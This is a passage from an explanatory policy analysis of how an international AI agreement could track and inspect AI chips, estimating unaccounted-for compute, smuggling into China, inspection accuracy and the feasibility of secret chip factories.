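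Inspectors can check a registry by sampling. If 1% of the registered chips are not where they should be, an inspector who checks 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access. The inspectors would count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure none left.

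Remote location checks would require fewer visits. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner.

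Someone who extracted the key could send replies from elsewhere, so the key needs strong protection. The method also can't locate a chip its owner has unplugged, although the lack of a reply would show that something was wrong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that security mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

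Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof chips locked to permitted uses as another possible mechanism. If the lock held, a smuggler could hide such a chip but not use it to break the rules. Nobody has yet built a version that could withstand tampering by a determined state.

### Counting the missing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers had produced 20.2 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of them to a particular company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known owners and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave very roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

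Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e), so its totals are not counts of physical chips. A million H100e could be a million H100s or about 440,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, so inspectors would have to count each model separately.

Even if the bound is right, it allows for a very large hidden project. Meta's main AI lab used about a million H100e in December 2025, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used about 1.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). On Parshall's assumptions, a million H100e would reach 10^27 FLOP in 15 days.

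The bound also assumes that no chip with a known owner is in a hidden facility. But a secret US government project could use chips that Microsoft or Google had bought openly, and a Chinese one could use some of China's 1.12 million chips. To rule this out, inspectors would have to count the chips in the owners' declared data centers.

Epoch AI derives the figure of 15.7 million from revenue, not from such a count. It starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. It then divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates and checks some of the results against what the companies invest. About a quarter of all Nvidia computing power still has no full breakdown by owner.

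Mistakes in such estimates can be as large as the supposed bound. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its world total, which was about a million H100e, or 5%, too high because Epoch had not subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category.

Another complication is that new chips spend months in warehouses, server factories and unfinished data centers. Epoch AI's essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 but that only 16 million were in operation. An authority therefore needs to account for chips in several places:

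missing chips = chips made − chips in declared facilities − chips in transit or storage − scrapped chips

Epoch AI's figures imply that inspectors would have to check four million H100 equivalents in transit or storage before they could tell whether a million were missing.

The totals for 2025 are also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled that year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch's Josh You, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Epoch's Luke Emberson, finds that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At these rates, the world would have between 54 and 67 million H100e at the end of 2026. If the share unaccounted for stayed at 5%, the upper bound would now be about three million.

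### How accurate must the count be?

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the tracking of new chips as independent, in principle, of the size threshold. The work of following one chip doesn't depend on the threshold, but the accuracy an authority needs depends heavily on how many missing chips it can tolerate.

An error of 1% in a count of 20.2 million chips leaves 202,000 unaccounted for, twice as many as the largest facility in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison holds. To rule out a hidden site of 10,000 chips from the records alone, the error would have to be below 0.05%, or below one in a million for a site of 16 chips.

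Splitting a training run over many small sites doesn't help the violator avoid this kind of accounting. A network of 131 sites with 16 chips each leaves the same gap in the records as a single site with about 2,100 chips. The size of the gap depends on the total number of chips the violator needs, which depends on the training limit and the length of the run.

The table uses Parshall's assumptions for a two-year run and treats the 20.2 million units as H100s. The last column shows how many randomly chosen registered chips inspectors would have to check to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

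| Training limit | Chips needed | Share of world total | Random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 19,800 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,100 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,980 | 1 in 10,000 | 31,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 198 | 1 in 100,000 | 303,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 20 | 1 in a million | 2.8 million |

At the highest limit, chip checks compare very well with a search for buildings, because an inspector could check many chips in one visit to a large data center. At the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, inspectors would have to check about a seventh of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten mention that stealing enough chips becomes easier as a violator needs fewer, but they don't work out how accurate the records would have to be.

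High accuracy is easier to achieve for chips than for nuclear material, because inspectors can count chips one by one but have to weigh and measure uranium. Each missing chip also has a last recorded holder, which gives investigators somewhere to start, whereas a suspicious building may have an entirely legitimate use.

Chips that leave the records for ordinary reasons are harder to deal with. If 1% of the world's chips broke down each year and their owners threw them away, another 202,000 would leave the records annually. A violator could also report working chips as scrap. The authority would have to collect broken chips or supervise their destruction.

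### What smuggling shows about tracking

Export controls have been far less accurate than this. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e have been smuggled into China, which is 33 times the number needed for a two-year run of 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI combined two estimates to get this figure. One is based on known cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain and has a median of 530,000. The other is based on the number of dealers in China and how much they sell, and gives 700,000. The first estimate depends largely on a guess that investigators and journalists have noticed about a quarter of the diverted chips, although the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80%. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, was also very uncertain, estimating that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.

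In the largest known case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI estimates contained about 141,000 H100e. Prosecutors explicitly claimed only that $510 million worth had reached China.

The second-largest case is a small example of chip accounting. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment containing only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Comparing the two figures showed that about 50,000 chips were unaccounted for, but not where they were. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

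Trade statistics can reveal a similar gap between countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were taking the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising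 Senate grilling*, 2026).

In his written submission, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had introduced a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone. He had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and he promised that Nvidia would keep investigating. Senators also pressed for the number of diverted chips, but important questions remain unanswered, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

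These cases are stronger evidence against the present controls than against chip tracking. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that export controls provide no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale. Dealers in China can also sell restricted chips without breaking Chinese law. An agreement that China joined could prohibit such sales and require proof that each chip had arrived, but a government could still secretly help the smugglers.

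### Chips sold before tracking began

Tracking new chips doesn't locate the ones already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect owners to declare most of these when an agreement begins, and authorities would have to check the declarations against sales records. Checking should be relatively easy for the largest owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chips that small companies have resold several times are much harder to trace.

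Starting to track chips early makes a large difference because the stock is growing so fast. About 6.7 million H100e were in use at the end of 2024 and 20.2 million a year later, and the figure for the end of 2026 is probably above 50 million. An authority that waited several years for chips with built-in location checks would have to search for far more chips made before tracking began. It could avoid much of this by starting with serial numbers, delivery records and inspections.

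If every new chip stays under supervision, inspectors only have to search for chips made before tracking began. A hidden facility could then expand or replace broken chips only from this older stock, while inspectors could keep searching for years. Inspectors can also use records to work out how many chips are missing. If they could account for all but 5,000, they would no longer need to look for a site with 10,000. If hundreds of thousands were missing and a search of large buildings found nothing, that would suggest the chips were in smaller ones.

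As chip production continues, a hidden stock of chips would also become smaller relative to those of legal projects, though this wouldn't help enforce a fixed limit on training. A million H100-equivalents was 5% of the world total at the end of 2025 but would be about 2% a year later.

### Secret chip factories

A state with a secret chip factory could avoid chip tracking altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten think building one for leading AI chips is impossible today because the plant would be too large and complex. They expect that to remain true in the coming years but give no date for when it might change. A secret factory would become feasible once a violation required so few chips, or such simple ones, that a small plant with older equipment could supply them.

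Even to make a small number of chips, a violator would need most of the machines that a large factory uses, along with extremely clean rooms, specialised chemicals and experienced engineers. They would also need a source of high-bandwidth memory and a way to package the chips. The quantity of silicon is a smaller obstacle. A standard wafer, the disc on which factories print chips, has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100's. If half of them worked, 20,000 processors would take fewer than 700 wafers, and a large factory handles tens of thousands a month.

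Better algorithms could make older chipmaking technology sufficient. At 16-bit precision, Parshall's two-year run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 39,500 H100s. If the computing needed for the same ability fell by a factor of three each year, about 490 H100s would be enough after four years. Nvidia's V100, which TSMC began making in 2017 without EUV machines, has about an eighth of an H100's speed, so about 3,900 V100s could replace them. A secret factory would then not need ASML's most advanced machines, though it would still be a major industrial plant.

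Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such a factory would always be larger and easier to find than the compute site it supplied, so the search for compute sites would fail first. They offer no measurements, but the example supports their argument. The 3,900 chips would draw about 3 MW with cooling, and their owner could divide them among many buildings, while the factory would have to keep most of its equipment together. Few companies make that equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking it along with the chips.

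Scher and Thiergart add that AI far more capable than people might invent ways of making chips that need none of the known factories.

A more immediate possibility is that a known factory making chips for cars or phones secretly makes some for AI. Inspectors would already know where the factory was, but they would have to check what it made. Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme would require a factory to stop production if inspectors could not track its output.
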